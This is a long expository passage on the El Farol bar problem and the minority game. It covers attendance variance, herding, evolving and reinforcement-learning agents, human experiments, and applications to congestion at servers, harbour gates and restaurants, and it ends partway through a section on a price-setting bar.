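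More than 60 people come in about 46% of weeks. If exactly 60 already counts as crowded, the figure is 54%. When attendance averages the threshold, the bar is therefore overcrowded about half the time. The only way to reduce this while keeping people's choices independent is to have them go less often. If each person goes with probability 0.5, more than 60 come in fewer than 2% of weeks, but ten places stay empty on average.

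Arthur's agents do much worse than this benchmark. In Zambrano's run of the original code, the standard deviation of attendance was 12.8, more than two and a half times what independent choice produces.

The figure also shows a limit of Zambrano's explanation. He concludes that the distribution of attendance approaches those of the Nash equilibria, in which agents randomise independently. But 100 independent agents can't produce a standard deviation above 5, whatever their individual probabilities. His proof equates correlated with Nash equilibria by comparing only the chance that attendance is at most 60, which fixes the middle of the distribution but not its width.

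### Why similar reasoning widens the swings

The extra width comes from agents who move together. Let *X*<sub>*i*</sub> be 1 if agent *i* goes and 0 if it stays home, so that attendance *A* is the sum of the 100 values. Then

Var(*A*) = (sum of the 100 individual variances) + 2 × (sum of the covariances of all 4,950 pairs).

The covariance of two agents is positive if they tend to go on the same nights and negative if one tends to go when the other stays home. Under the capacity-matching rule every covariance is zero, so the variance of attendance is the sum of the 100 agents' individual variances of 0.24, which is 24.

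If agents still go 60% of the time but each pair's choices have a correlation of *r*, the variance of attendance becomes 24 × (1 + 99*r*). Because *r* is multiplied by 99, even a slight correlation has a large effect. A correlation of 0.06, which would be hard to notice by watching two people, raises the standard deviation to about 12.9, almost exactly the value from Arthur's code. A correlation of −0.01 between every pair would nearly eliminate the swings.

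Shared predictors make agents' choices positively correlated. Suppose the town has ten groups of ten, and everyone in a group acts on the same predictor. If the groups are independent, the variance of attendance is 10 × 10² × 0.24 = 240 and the standard deviation is 15.5. The estimate by Johnson, Hart and Hui also gives a group size of ten when agents hold 6 predictors from a pool of 60.

Opposed predictors make agents' choices negatively correlated. If one group of ten goes exactly when another group of ten stays home, together they send ten people every week and add nothing to the variance in attendance. Kets attributes good coordination to this opposition. A rule such as "switch after a crowded night" makes sense only if other agents follow the contrary rule, and the swings are small when about equal numbers follow each. How many agents end up opposed rather than alike depends on how many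 different rules are available to them, and physicists have worked out this relationship in detail using a simpler game.

### The minority game

Challet and Zhang, in *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game*, reduced the bar problem to a choice between two sides, 0 and 1. An odd number of agents, *N*, choose a side each round, and those on the less crowded side win. Agents remember only which side won each of the last *m* rounds, and they don't forecast attendance.

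A strategy is a table that names a side for every possible history of *m* results. There are 2<sup>*m*</sup> such histories. For *m* = 2 there are four, and an agent might hold these two tables:

| Last two winning sides | First table | Second table |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1 |

Each agent draws its tables at random before the game starts and keeps them. A round then runs as follows:

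1. The agent looks up the latest history in the table that has the most points so far, and joins the side it names.
2. The side with fewer agents wins, and this result joins the public record.
3. Every table that named the winning side gains a point, whether or not the agent used it.

Suppose side 1 has won twice in a row and the first table has the most points, so the agent joins side 0. If side 1 wins again, the second table gains a point and the first doesn't. After enough such rounds, the agent will switch to the second table.

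The two sides are interchangeable, so attendance on either side averages half the agents, and only the swings around that average are left to study. Larger swings waste more, because fewer agents win. With 101 agents, a split of 51 to 50 produces 50 winners, while a split of 100 to 1 produces one. If everyone tossed a fair coin, the variance of attendance would be *N*/4, which gives 101 agents a standard deviation of about 5.

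In simulations with 1,001 agents, Challet and Zhang found that attendance swung less as the agents' memory increased from 6 to 8 to 10. They credited the agents' greater "brain size". Later work showed that the improvement reverses.

### Herding, coordination and near-random play

Savit, Manuca and Riolo, in *Adaptive Competition, Market Efficiency, Phase Transitions and Spin-Glasses*, ran the game with 101 agents and two tables each for a range of memories. The swings were much larger than under coin tossing when memory was short, fell below that level to a minimum at *m* = 6, and then climbed slowly back towards it. When they varied the number of agents as well, the variance per agent depended almost entirely on one ratio, the number of possible histories divided by the number of agents:

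α = 2<sup>*m*</sup>/*N*.

The number of substantially different tables matters more than the far larger number of possible ones. A table has 2<sup>*m*</sup> rows with two options each, so there are 2 to the power 2<sup>*m*</sup> possible tables, more than four billion for *m* = 5. But two tables that differ in only a few rows nearly always send their owners to the same side. Yeung and Zhang (2008) explain in *Minority Games* that a much smaller set of 2<sup>*m*+1</sup> tables, in which any two disagree in at least half their rows, reproduces the behaviour of the full set. This smaller number should be compared with the number of tables the agents hold, which is 202 for 101 agents with two each.

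| Memory *m* | Histories | α for 101 agents | Clearly different tables | Swings compared with coin tossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.04 | 8 | much larger |
| 6 | 64 | 0.63 | 128 | smaller |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10.1 | 2,048 | about the same |

Agents with short memories herd, and Savit and colleagues trace how by following a single history, say "0, 1". The first time it occurs, the tables have no record on it and the agents split almost evenly. Suppose side 1 wins narrowly. Every table that lists side 1 after "0, 1" gains a point. At the next occurrence, an agent will join side 1 if either of its tables lists side 1, and only a quarter of agents hold two tables that both list side 0. About three quarters therefore join side 1 and lose. The tables that list side 0 then gain a point, the scores are level again, and the third occurrence produces another almost even split.

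The attendance figures support this. In *Competition, efficiency and collective behavior in the "El Farol" bar model*, De Cara, Pla and Guinea found that attendance falls into three clusters over part of this range. Half of all rounds fall in a central cluster that resembles the result of coin tossing, and a quarter fall in each of the clusters on either side. Agents who hold the highest-scoring tables do worse than those who don't, because so many others make the same choice.

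When agents herd, the swings in attendance grow in proportion to *N*, whereas under coin tossing they grow only with the square root of *N*. Multiplying the number of agents by ten makes the swings ten times as large under herding, but only about three times as large under coin tossing.

Agents can't predict the winning side better by studying the record harder. According to *The Structure of Adaptive Competition in Minority Games*, the number of wins for side 1 after any given history never differs by more than one from the number for side 0. A table that assigns a fixed choice to each history will therefore be right about half the time. Savit and colleagues found a pattern in the last five results of games with a memory of 4, but agents who remember only four results can't use it.

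At intermediate memory, the agents have enough different tables to spread out, and enough of them hold opposed tables for their choices to cancel. Attendance swings less than it would if the agents tossed coins, and some agents win more than half the time. Many settle permanently on one table. No agent tries to help the others or knows which tables they hold. For two tables per agent, Yeung and Zhang report a calculated turning point of α = 0.3374. With 101 agents, this corresponds to a memory just above *m* = 5, which fits the minimum at *m* = 6 in the simulations because memory must be a whole number.

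With a long memory, almost no two agents have similar or opposite tables. Their choices are therefore nearly independent, and the crowd behaves much as if each agent tossed a coin.

Each extra table per agent raises the turning point by about 0.5 in α. This probably explains why Challet and Zhang saw only improvement. They gave agents five tables in most of their runs, which puts the turning point for 1,001 agents at a memory of almost 11, just beyond the longest memory they compared.

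In experiments that Yeung and Zhang describe, Andrea Cavagna replaced the real record with random strings and showed every agent the same string at the same time. The swings hardly changed. The record provides a set of shared cues, and *m* determines how many different cues there are. Agents coordinate by responding to the cues differently, and the cues need not contain any information about the past. This suggests that the result is not a lesson about how much of the past people should remember.

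Two changes to the agents reduce herding without changing their memory. One is to let them sometimes use a table other than their best. Kets describes this noise as limiting overreaction, which reduces the swings only below the turning point. The other is to have agents allow for their own effect on the result. An agent in the minority game normally credits an unused table that would have put it on the winning side, even if its own move there would have made that side the majority. Agents who correct for this settle into a pure equilibrium, with the split as even as an odd number of agents allows. Arthur's agents also ignore their own effect when they score predictors they didn't use.

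### From the minority game back to the bar

Challet and colleagues applied these results to the bar by simplifying its predictors until they matched the tables of the minority game. They first replaced each predictor with the choice it recommends, go or stay home, because a forecast affects attendance only through that choice. They then replaced each past attendance figure with whether the bar was crowded, which reduces the number of possible two-week histories from 101² = 10,201 to four. A predictor that uses the past *m* weeks thus becomes a table with 2<sup>*m*</sup> rows.

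The remaining difference is the threshold, which is 60% of the agents instead of half. To allow for this, the modeller chooses the probability *a* that the program fills any given row with "go". When *a* equals the threshold divided by the number of agents (0.6 at Arthur's bar), the swings follow the same equations as in the minority game and have the same turning point.

The bar therefore has a best memory length, because agents herd when memory is too short and attendance is nearly random when it is too long. For 100 agents with two tables each, 2<sup>*m*</sup> should be about 0.3374 × 100, or 34, which makes *m* about five weeks. The paper's introduction gives a formula, α<sub>*c*</sub> log<sub>2</sub> *N*, that would make it about two weeks. That formula conflicts with the paper's definition of the ratio, which leads to log<sub>2</sub>(α<sub>*c*</sub>*N*), and a two-week memory would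 put 100 agents deep in the herding range. For agents with six tables, the smallest number Arthur mentions, the minority game's approximation gives about eight weeks.

These lengths apply to agents who remember only whether the bar was crowded. Arthur's predictors use attendance figures, and an average of the last eight figures differs greatly from a table based on which of those eight weeks were crowded. The comparison between the variety of rules and the number of agents using them should still carry over. Arthur had only a few dozen predictors for 100 agents, each holding at least six, so the variety was low by that standard. The standard deviation of 12.8 is what one would expect from agents who herd.

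The match with the minority game also requires consistent predictors. When attendance has hovered around some level, a consistent predictor forecasts about that level, and across the whole pool about 60% of recommendations should be to go. Challet and colleagues show why by counting the agents who are free to choose. Suppose each of 100 agents has two tables, and let *a* be the probability that a table recommends going after a given history. When *a* is 0.6, both tables recommend going for 36 agents and staying for 16. The other 48 can do either, so attendance can be anything from 36 to 84, and scoring can bring it to 60. When *a* is 0.3, 49 agents have no table that recommends going, so at most 51 can come and learning cannot raise attendance to 60.

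The margin is narrower when there are many histories, because an agent that picks a table to correct attendance after one history also changes its behaviour after all the others. A bias too small to notice in any single predictor can then keep average attendance away from the threshold. In *El Farol revisited*, Lus, Aydin and colleagues (2005) likewise found that the mean and variance of attendance depend strongly on the threshold. They propose that attendance converges to the threshold the agents perceive, which may differ from the one the bar imposes.

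In simulations by Challet and colleagues, however, attendance among short-memory agents swung most under perfect consistency, when the agents' tables were exactly unbiased. A slight bias in either direction reduced the swings because it left more agents with one table that was usually better than the other, so fewer of them switched at the same moment.

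## What changes when agents learn in other ways

Arthur's agents choose among predictors they receive at the start and can never improve. He guessed that a crowd with evolving predictors would behave much the same way. Researchers have since tested that guess and also tried agents that make no forecasts.

### Predictors that evolve

Fogel, Chellapilla and Angeline (1999), in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality Reconsidered*, kept Arthur's 100 agents and his threshold of 60. They gave each agent ten random predictors, each a weighted sum of one to ten past attendance figures plus a constant. Before every weekly decision, an agent improved its predictors by a process modelled on natural selection:

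1. It copied each of its ten predictors, making small random changes to the weights and sometimes adding or dropping a week of memory.
2. It tested all 20 on the past 12 weeks and added up their squared errors.
3. It kept the best ten.
4. After ten such generations, it acted on the forecast of its best predictor.

Fogel and colleagues ran the program 300 times, for 982 weeks each time. Average attendance from week 101 on was 56.3. In a typical run, the standard deviation of weekly attendance was 17.6, compared with 12.8 in Zambrano's run of Arthur's code and 4.9 under the capacity-matching rule. If all agents go equally often, a standard deviation of 17.6 implies a correlation of about 0.12 between any two agents' choices, twice that for Arthur's agents. None of the runs settled at 60, and statistical tests showed no cycles, trends or signs of chaos.

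Attendance swings more widely in Fogel and colleagues' model than in Arthur's, but the difference is one of degree. Fogel and colleagues overstated it by describing Arthur's model as stable and their own as having large, lasting oscillations. Arthur claimed only that *average* attendance converged, and his weekly figures never settled either.

Evolution also explains only part of the lower average. Rand and Stonedahl built a similar model in which they could switch evolution off. Average attendance was 57.7 without evolution and 56.5 with ten generations a week. If their model is representative, about two thirds of the gap between Arthur's 60 and these results comes from using random weighted sums as predictors.

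In the simulations by Fogel and colleagues, the frequency of each attendance level did settle. They counted how often each attendance figure followed each other one, calculated long-run frequencies from those counts, and found that these matched those in 300 fresh runs. They took the match as evidence that the odds for next week's attendance depend only on this week's. The match can't show that, because once the frequencies are stable, a table of week-to-week changes will reproduce them even if earlier weeks also matter.

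### More computation, poorer use of the bar

Rand and Stonedahl tested whether agents that compute more use the bar better. The agents evolved their predictors for between 0 and 20 generations per week, mainly by combining parts of two old predictors to make a new one. Average attendance tended to fall as the number of generations rose.

Average attendance doesn't show how many visitors enjoyed their evening. If 59 people come one week and 61 the next, the average is 60, but only the first week's 59 visitors enjoy themselves. Rand and Stonedahl therefore also counted satisfied visitors, scoring an overcrowded week as zero. The number of satisfied visitors fell more clearly than attendance did, while the swings in attendance grew.

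This probably happens because the agents' predictors become more alike. Every agent fits its predictors to the same ten weeks of attendance, so more searching brings all the predictors closer to the same best fit, and agents with similar forecasts go to the bar or stay home at the same time. Rand and Stonedahl suggested this explanation but didn't measure how similar the predictors became. Cohen and Restrepo's proof that agents with unlimited strategies make almost the same forecast gives it some support.

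Rand and Stonedahl also expected poor use of the bar at the other extreme, because only 50 people attend on average when agents toss a fair coin. This result depends on the coin's odds. The capacity-matching rule takes hardly any more computation and gives an average attendance of 60.

### Learning from payoffs alone

Agents can also learn without forecasting, by repeating choices that have worked well, which is called reinforcement learning. According to *AI-Farol* (Polenakis, Kastampolidou and Andronikos, 2026), Reiner Franke was among the first to model such agents in the El Farol problem. Franke relied on simulations, and Whitehead later proved the long-run outcome of one version of the process.

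Whitehead used a learning rule by Ido Erev and Alvin Roth, and pictured it as each agent having an urn of coloured balls. The agent draws a ball at random, goes to the bar if the ball is green and stays home if it is red. It then puts the ball back and adds a number of balls of the same colour equal to the payoff it received. All payoffs must be positive, because an urn can't hold a negative number of balls.

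Suppose an uncrowded evening pays 3, staying home pays 2 and a crowded evening pays 1. An agent with 6 green and 4 red balls goes with a probability of 60%. After one week, that probability becomes

- 9/13, or 69%, if it went and found room;
- 7/11, or 64%, if it went and the bar was crowded;
- 6/12, or 50%, if it stayed home.

Even a bad evening makes another visit more likely, because every payoff adds balls. Over many weeks, what counts is which colour accumulates faster. If *y* is the agent's probability of going and *Q* is the number of balls in its urn, the expected change in *y* is approximately

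*y*(1 − *y*) × (average payoff from going − payoff from staying home) / *Q*.

The changes shrink as the urn fills, so early experience has the largest effect. They also shrink as *y* approaches 0 or 1, where habits become nearly fixed.

Whitehead proved that, with probability one, this process ends in a pure equilibrium. With Arthur's numbers, 60 agents end up always going and the other 40 almost never go. The equilibrium in which everyone randomises doesn't last, because each agent faces a crowd made up only of the other agents. Suppose 98 agents go with probability 0.6, one with probability 0.7 and one with probability 0.5. The agent with probability 0.7 faces an average of 98 × 0.6 + 0.5 = 59.3 other visitors, while the agent with probability 0.5 faces 98 × 0.6 + 0.7 = 59.5. Going is therefore slightly better for the agent that already goes more often, and the gap between the two tends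 to widen.

The proof first uses the fact that the bar game has a potential, a single quantity that rises whenever one agent changes its behaviour to its own advantage. On average, the agents' changes therefore keep raising the potential until the process reaches a resting point. Whitehead then showed that the process can't come to rest where agents still randomise, because small differences between them grow.

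The theorem covers only the limit of endless repetition, so it doesn't show how long the sorting takes. In the example, the crowds the two agents can expect differ by a fifth of a person, and the agents' adjustments get smaller every week. The agents could therefore appear to choose at random for years before they sort themselves.

### Efficiency and fairness

Sorting fills the bar without overcrowding it, but the 40 agents who end up at home lose out. In *Fair and Efficient Solutions to the Santa Fe Bar Problem*, Farago, Greenwald and Hall treat efficiency and fairness as separate standards. An outcome is efficient if it maximizes the agents' total payoff, and fair if agents with the same tastes are equally likely to go.

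An uncrowded visit scores 1, a crowded one −1 and an evening at home 0. Sixty regulars then score a total of 60 a week, while the total in the fair equilibrium, in which everyone randomises, is close to zero.

Farago and colleagues simulated learning rules that lead to each kind of outcome. Under one rule, fictitious play, an agent goes if the bar has been uncrowded in more than half of past weeks. All agents see the same record, so they all go or all stay home. When each agent instead counted only the nights on which it went, their records differed, and attendance converged to exactly 60, with the same people going every week. An agent whose own record drops below half uncrowded stops going, so it never collects the evidence that would bring it back. The outcome is therefore rigid as well as unfair, because the agents who had stopped going would not find out if the bar added 20 places.

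Under the other rule, no-regret learning, agents choose at random but gradually favour whichever action would have earned more so far. Average attendance was 60.04, and every agent went about 60% of the time. The reported variance of 5.11 is probably a standard deviation, because if each agent independently had a 60% chance of going, attendance would have a standard deviation of 4.9 and a variance of 24. These agents also adjusted when Farago and colleagues changed the capacity during a run. But they need more information, because they must know whether the bar was crowded even on nights they stayed home.

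That extra information also explains why the no-regret agents didn't sort. In Farago and colleagues' version of the rule, every agent scores a visit by the actual attendance, whether or not it was there. All 100 agents therefore have the same scores and the same probability of going. Whitehead's agents learn only from their own experience, so chance differences early on lead them to behave differently. Whitehead adds that agents who always learn the attendance also sort, but this would require them to count themselves in the crowd. On a night with exactly 60 visitors, an agent at home would then count itself as the 61st.

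An outcome can be both fair and efficient. If the agents formed five groups of 20 and took turns, with three groups going each week, attendance would be 60 every time and everyone would go three weeks in five. None of these learning rules produced such a rota, and Arthur's agents can't agree on one beforehand.

Farago and colleagues instead redesigned the game so that visitors pay an entrance fee, which is shared among the people who stay home. With the payoffs above, a fee of 0.4 from each of 60 visitors would give each of the other 40 people 0.6 and leave each visitor with 0.6, so nobody would mind which group they were in. In the simulations, enjoyment varied smoothly with attendance, and a "mayor" who didn't know people's tastes set the fee. The mayor kept moving the fee in one direction until average payoffs fell, then reversed. Agents who learned only from their own payoffs came close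 to a fair and efficient outcome. However, somebody has to collect the money, which gives up the independence that made the original problem interesting.

Even without a fee, some agents may end up worse off while helping the others. Polenakis and colleagues describe work by Luis Miramontes Hercog and Terence Fogarty, whose agents used evolving sets of if-then rules. A "vacillating agent" emerged, which lost payoff by changing its behaviour in ways that steadied attendance for everyone else. One such agent can offset a change of only one person, so it could help a crowd whose other members have nearly fixed habits, but not one whose attendance swings by a dozen or more.

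### Experiments with people

When people play for money, average attendance also comes close to capacity. *Exploration vs Exploitation, Impulse Balance Equilibrium, and a Specification Test* (Kirman, Laisney and Pezanis-Christou, 2018) reports an experiment with 240 students in Spain. They played in groups of ten for 150 rounds, with room for six. The instructions used neutral labels and didn't mention a bar. After each round, the players learned how many had stayed out.

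In the version closest to Arthur's bar, students entered 62% of the time when an uncrowded visit paid little and 65% when it paid more. In the equilibrium where everyone randomises, the rates would be 61% and 67%. Across all versions, average entry did not differ significantly from that equilibrium in 16 of 24 groups. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman called this kind of result "magic", because players reach it without any way to coordinate.

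The average doesn't show that every player went with the same probability. Kirman and colleagues tested two models in which everyone behaves alike. In one, players sometimes try the less attractive option to see how it is doing. In the other, they react to payoffs they have missed. The data contradicted the first model in 17 of the 24 groups and the second in all 24. People evidently differ, but these results don't show that they sort into those who always go and those who always stay away.

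When the game isn't repeated, average attendance can be far from equilibrium. Guarnieri and Spadoni (2024), in *Norms and anti-coordination*, recruited 1,299 people in Britain for an online game in which three people choose whether to go to a place with room for two. An uncrowded visit paid 40 pence, staying home 20 pence and a crowded visit nothing. In equilibrium, each person would go 71% of the time. Of the 331 people who received no hints, only 47% went. At that rate, going paid about 31 pence on average, 11 pence more than staying home. Most participants who were asked said that staying home was the right thing to do, which may partly explain the low attendance.

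Participants also tended to do the opposite of what Arthur's rule prescribes. Of those who thought most others would go out, 83% went out themselves, compared with 24% of those who thought most would stay home. They may have assumed that others think as they do, or adopted what they took to be normal behaviour. When the experimenters told people that earlier participants expected most others to go out, attendance fell to 37%, as Arthur would predict. People seem more likely to avoid a crowd when someone else forecasts it than when they expect it themselves.

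Guarnieri and Spadoni also summarise earlier experiments. In a repeated bar game, Leady found that players copied the strategies that had been most successful and tended not to settle into a pure equilibrium. In minority games, Bottazzi and Devetag found that showing players each other's individual choices did not make the group more efficient. Linde and colleagues had participants write strategies for many rounds ahead, and few of these strategies fitted an equilibrium, but the overall results came close to what game theory predicts.

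### What depends on the learning rule

The table compares the simulated and proved results for 100 agents and a threshold of 60. Arthur's row uses Zambrano's run of the original code.

| Learning rule | What agents learn from | Average attendance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arthur's fixed predictors | public record | 59.1 | 12.8 |
| Evolving predictors | public record | 56.4 | 17.6 |
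| No-regret learning | public record | 60.0 | about 5 |
| Fictitious play, own visits only | own visits | 60 | 0 once settled |
| Erev and Roth's reinforcement rule | own payoffs | 60 in the limit | 0 in the limit |

The most robust finding is that average attendance is close to the threshold. This occurs under all five rules and in the repeated experiments with students, though the average can differ from the threshold by several people. This result also requires the least of the agents, since Challet and colleagues showed that they can reach it with no intelligence at all.

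How agents learn strongly affects the size of the attendance swings and how visits are divided among them. In these examples, agents that learn from the public record keep attendance moving, while those that learn from their own visits settle into fixed roles. However, minority-game agents that use the public record also settle, reaching a pure equilibrium, when they allow for their own effect on the result. Agents can stop moving together when they learn different things from the same evening, but under the rules tested here, some of them then stay home permanently.

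## From a bar to a shared resource: what a simulation has to add

Arthur's bar lets everybody in and empties before the next round, and an agent who stays home loses only one evening. A computer server, a harbour gate or a charging station may differ on all of these points. A modeller who applies the bar problem to such a resource has to make choices that Arthur didn't need to make, and each choice can change the results.

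### From bar-goers to trucks and sockets

The agents may be people, trucks or programs, and the resource is whatever they compete for. Its limit can be a threshold or a capacity. The bar has only a threshold, because the 61st visitor gets in and makes the evening worse for everyone. A charging station with three sockets has a capacity, because a fourth car can't plug in. Some resources have both, such as an internet connection, which slows down well before it stops accepting traffic.

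Service can also last longer than one round. If a car needs four ticks to charge, it occupies its socket for three more ticks after the current one, so one overload can lead to another.

Arthur's agents all read the same attendance record, but users of a server often find out how busy it is only by trying to connect, so those who stay away don't learn how busy it was.

Staying away may cause more problems for trucks and drones than it does for bar-goers. A dispatcher who holds a truck back today still has to deliver its container tomorrow. Forecasting helps only with demand that can wait, and a drone with an almost empty battery can't.

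Finally, the modeller has to say what counts as success. Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, distinguish the "private utility" that each agent pursues from the "world utility" by which a designer judges the whole system. A designer has to take people's wishes largely as given, but can choose what machines pursue, and so has to find private utilities that lead the group to a high world utility. Arthur worked in the opposite direction, starting with the agents and studying the attendance they produced.

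### Five agents and three places

A small example shows how much depends on what happens in an overload. Five agents each decide whether to use a resource with three places. If four or five arrive, the resource could follow one of three service rules:

- it serves all of them badly, as the bar does;
- it serves the first three well and sends the rest away;
- it serves nobody, like a server that crashes.

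Suppose good service is worth 1, bad service 0.25 and no service 0, while an agent that stays away gets 0.5 from some alternative. The order of arrival is random. If each agent goes with probability *p*, the probability that at most two of an agent's four peers also go is 1 − 4*p*³ + 3*p*⁴. Under the capacity-matching rule, *p* is 3/5 and this probability is 52%.

The table shows how many agents get good service under that rule, and what happens in the equilibrium where all agents go with the same probability.

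| In an overload | Well served per round at *p* = 0.6 | Equilibrium *p* | Rounds with an overload | Well served per round in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all served badly | 1.57 | 0.71 | 55% | 1.18 |
| first three served | 2.59 | 1 | 100% | 3 |
| nobody served | 1.57 | 0.61 | 36% | 1.54 |

If the resource serves the first three agents to arrive, every agent should always go. Even when all five arrive, each has a three-in-five chance of a place, worth 0.6 on average, which is more than the 0.5 for staying away. The resource is overloaded in every round, yet the agents do better than under the other two rules, where they average 0.5, so counting overloads is a poor way to compare resources that treat latecomers differently.

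This result depends on failed trips carrying no penalty. If a failed trip carries a penalty of 0.5, an agent whose four rivals are certain to go has an expected payoff of only 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.4, and in equilibrium agents go about 90% of the time.

The value of staying away matters just as much, and it is lower when agents need the resource more. If an overloaded resource serves nobody and this value falls from 0.5 to 0.2, the equilibrium probability of going rises from 0.61 to 0.79. Overloads then occur in 71% of rounds, and the average number of agents served falls from 1.54 to 0.79.

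### Internet users who form habits

In *The El Farol Problem and the Internet*, Bell and Sethares (1999) used the bar problem to study internet congestion, which can arise when many users try to reach the same server at once. The two difficulties they saw were that the resource can be congested and that its users can fail to coordinate.

Bell (1999), in *Reinforcement Learning in a Nonstationary Environment*, distinguishes the bar problem from the usual overuse of a public good. Fully informed, self-interested people may still overuse a fishery, but bar-goers who could predict one another perfectly would never exceed the threshold, because nobody wants to be the 61st visitor. Congestion at the bar comes from uncertainty about what others will do. Randomising doesn't remove this congestion, and in equilibrium agents still go more often than is best for the group.

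Bell and Sethares proposed a much simpler rule than Arthur's. Each agent has a habit, such as going every fourth day, and adjusts it after each visit. Wilensky, in *El Farol Network Congestion*, implements the rule in NetLogo:

1. Each agent starts with a random interval between visits, from 1 to 20 days, and a random day for its first visit.
2. When its countdown ends, the agent goes and sees how many others are there.
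3. If attendance is above the threshold, it lengthens its interval by a fixed step.
4. If attendance is below a lower limit, it shortens its interval by the same step, though never below one day.
5. If attendance is between the two limits, it keeps its interval. It then starts a new countdown.

If none of the 100 agents adjusted their starting intervals, only about 18 would go each day, because the average of 1/1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on up to 1/20 is 0.18. In the posted code, the countdown for any interval longer than one day ends a day early, so the starting crowd is a little larger. The first visitors find plenty of room and return sooner. Attendance could reach 60 a day if, for example, 20 agents went daily and the other 80 went every other day, 40 of them on each day.

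Bell and Sethares (2001), in *Avoiding global congestion using decentralized adaptive agents*, compare the rule to least mean squares, a standard signal-processing method that repeatedly adjusts an estimate slightly to reduce its latest error. Engineers normally want such a method to find an accurate value quickly, but here the aim is a degree of coordination across the group, which agents can achieve with very different intervals.

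The step affects frequent visitors more than rare ones. Adding one day between visits halves the visits of an agent that comes daily, but reduces those of an agent that comes every ten days by only 9%. Frequent visitors also adjust more often, because they learn from every visit, so most of the correction comes from them.

Wilensky's model has a switch that reports attendance to all agents, even those who stayed away. With the switch off, the numbers of frequent and occasional visitors tend to settle, and average attendance approaches the lower limit. This makes sense for a crowd that starts small, since agents stop shortening their intervals once attendance reaches that limit. With the switch on, all agents lengthen or shorten their intervals together, and usually they all go or all stay away. Farago and colleagues found a similar contrast between public and private records, but some of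 their agents stopped going for good. Under the habit rule, every agent eventually returns and can notice that the resource has grown, though an agent with a 20-day interval may take weeks to do so.

Bell's simulations show that some such rules can at first favour the worse action, which matters when testing them. She placed a single learning agent among 29 others who each went with a fixed probability of 0.61. The average payoff was about 0.94 for going and 1.02 for staying home, so the learner should have stayed home. Using a standard computer-science rule, which averages the payoff of each action and reduces experimentation over time, the agent soon moved towards staying home. Under two versions of Erev and Roth's reinforcement rule, its probability of going rose from 0.6 to about 0.8 before it began to fall.

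When all the agents were learning, the ranking reversed. Agents using Erev and Roth's rules often reached a stable average attendance quickly, although each agent learned slowly and erratically. Agents using the computer-science rule often attended too often in the early and middle stages. An engineer who tested the rules on one device in a steady environment would therefore have chosen the rule that made a whole network more crowded at first.

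### Trucks at a harbour gate

Trucks idling in queues at marine terminal gates cause pollution. Some terminals tried to shorten the queues by showing their gates live on webcams, assuming that dispatchers and drivers would then choose sensible departure times. Sharif, Huynh and Vidal (2011), in *Application of El Farol model for managing marine terminal gate congestion*, used a multi-agent simulation to study this situation as a version of the bar problem.

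A webcam doesn't remove the bar problem the way looking through a lunch-room door does, because a dispatcher sees the queue when the truck departs, and the queue can change before it arrives. Other dispatchers who saw the same picture may have sent their own trucks in the meantime.

Suppose the gate handles 20 trucks an hour and the drive takes an hour. At nine o'clock the camera shows an empty gate, and 40 trucks set off. They arrive together at ten, and the last driver waits almost two hours. Dispatchers who check at ten or eleven see a queue and hold their trucks back. At noon the gate is clear, so the next 40 set off, but it stands idle until they arrive at one. The gate handles 40 trucks in each three-hour cycle, when it could handle 60.

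A sharper camera image would help no more than a better shared forecast does at Arthur's bar. To avoid crowding, dispatchers have to respond to the image differently from one another, or estimate how many others are already on the road. The length of the drive also matters, because a driver parked beside the gate could wait for a gap, while one three hours away learns little from the camera.

### Many small restaurants

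A harbour gate is one resource with one queue. If demand is spread over many small resources, agents can fail to coordinate even when there is enough for everyone. The Kolkata Paise Restaurant problem describes this case and is named after the cheap fixed-price eateries once common in Kolkata. Each day, *N* agents choose at the same time among *N* restaurants, each of which can serve one person a day. If several agents pick the same restaurant, it serves one of them at random, and the others have no time to look elsewhere.

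Suppose each of *N* agents chooses one of *N* restaurants at random. The probability that a given agent doesn't choose a given restaurant is 1 − 1/*N*, so the probability that nobody chooses it is (1 − 1/*N*)<sup>*N*</sup>. For large *N* this approaches 1/*e*, or about 37%. The other 63% of restaurants have at least one customer and serve one meal each, so 63% of the agents eat.

Polenakis and colleagues give the figure for random choice as 37%. They use a harsher service rule, under which a restaurant that attracts several customers serves none of them. Only restaurants with exactly one customer then count. The probability of exactly one is

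*N* × (1/*N*) × (1 − 1/*N*)<sup>*N*−1</sup>,

which also approaches 1/*e*. With many restaurants, about 37% are empty, 37% have one customer and 26% have more than one. The two figures for random choice differ by that last 26%, which serve a meal under the original rule and none under the harsher one.

The difference matters when judging how much learning helps. Polenakis and colleagues write that learning can raise the share to between 50% and 80%. The upper end is close to a result of about 79% under the original rule, where random choice already gives 63%. If the range comes from that version of the problem, comparing it with 37% makes the gain look more than twice as large as it is.

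Under the rule that achieves 79%, each agent considers only how crowded its own restaurant was yesterday. An agent who shared a restaurant with *n* − 1 others returns with probability 1/*n* and otherwise picks another restaurant at random, so on average one of the *n* returns. An agent who was alone always comes back, so a successful match can last until somebody else turns up. But the agents decide independently, so when two have shared a restaurant, there is a one-in-four chance that both leave and a one-in-four chance that both return.

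A coordinator could feed everyone from the first day by giving each agent a number, sending it to the restaurant with that number and moving every agent to the next restaurant each day. Without a coordinator, agents can do the same if they agree beforehand on an order, such as alphabetical order. A rota would have filled Arthur's bar fairly in the same way, and it would have required the same prior agreement.

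### A bar that sets prices

In all these models, the resource does nothing to influence demand. In two 2026 papers, Polenakis and colleagues let the bar set a price and learn from its customers' reactions. They also limit what the customers see.

*Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* sets out the model without simulating it. Each round has the following order:

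1. The bar chooses a discount from its standard price.
2. The agents see the price and decide whether to go.
3. Each visitor receives the enjoyment of the evening, which depends on the crowd, minus the price. The bar receives its takings minus its costs.
4. Visitors see who else is there and update their beliefs about how often those people go. Agents who stayed home see nothing.
5. The bar records attendance and revenue and updates its pricing.

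In the model's formula, a visitor on a night when *K* people attend sees the *K* − 1 others present, although the model is described as showing visitors only a subset of them. Visitors therefore learn the full attendance, and only those who stay home lack information. What visitors see can still mislead them, because an agent who mostly goes on quiet nights will think that the others rarely go out.

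Polenakis and colleagues simulated the price-setting bar with ten agents. They compared four kinds of agent:

- heuristic agents average their recent observations;
- Bayesian agents update estimated probabilities;
- no-regret agents shift towards attendance rules that would have paid best;
- Q-learning agents estimate the value of each action by trial and error.

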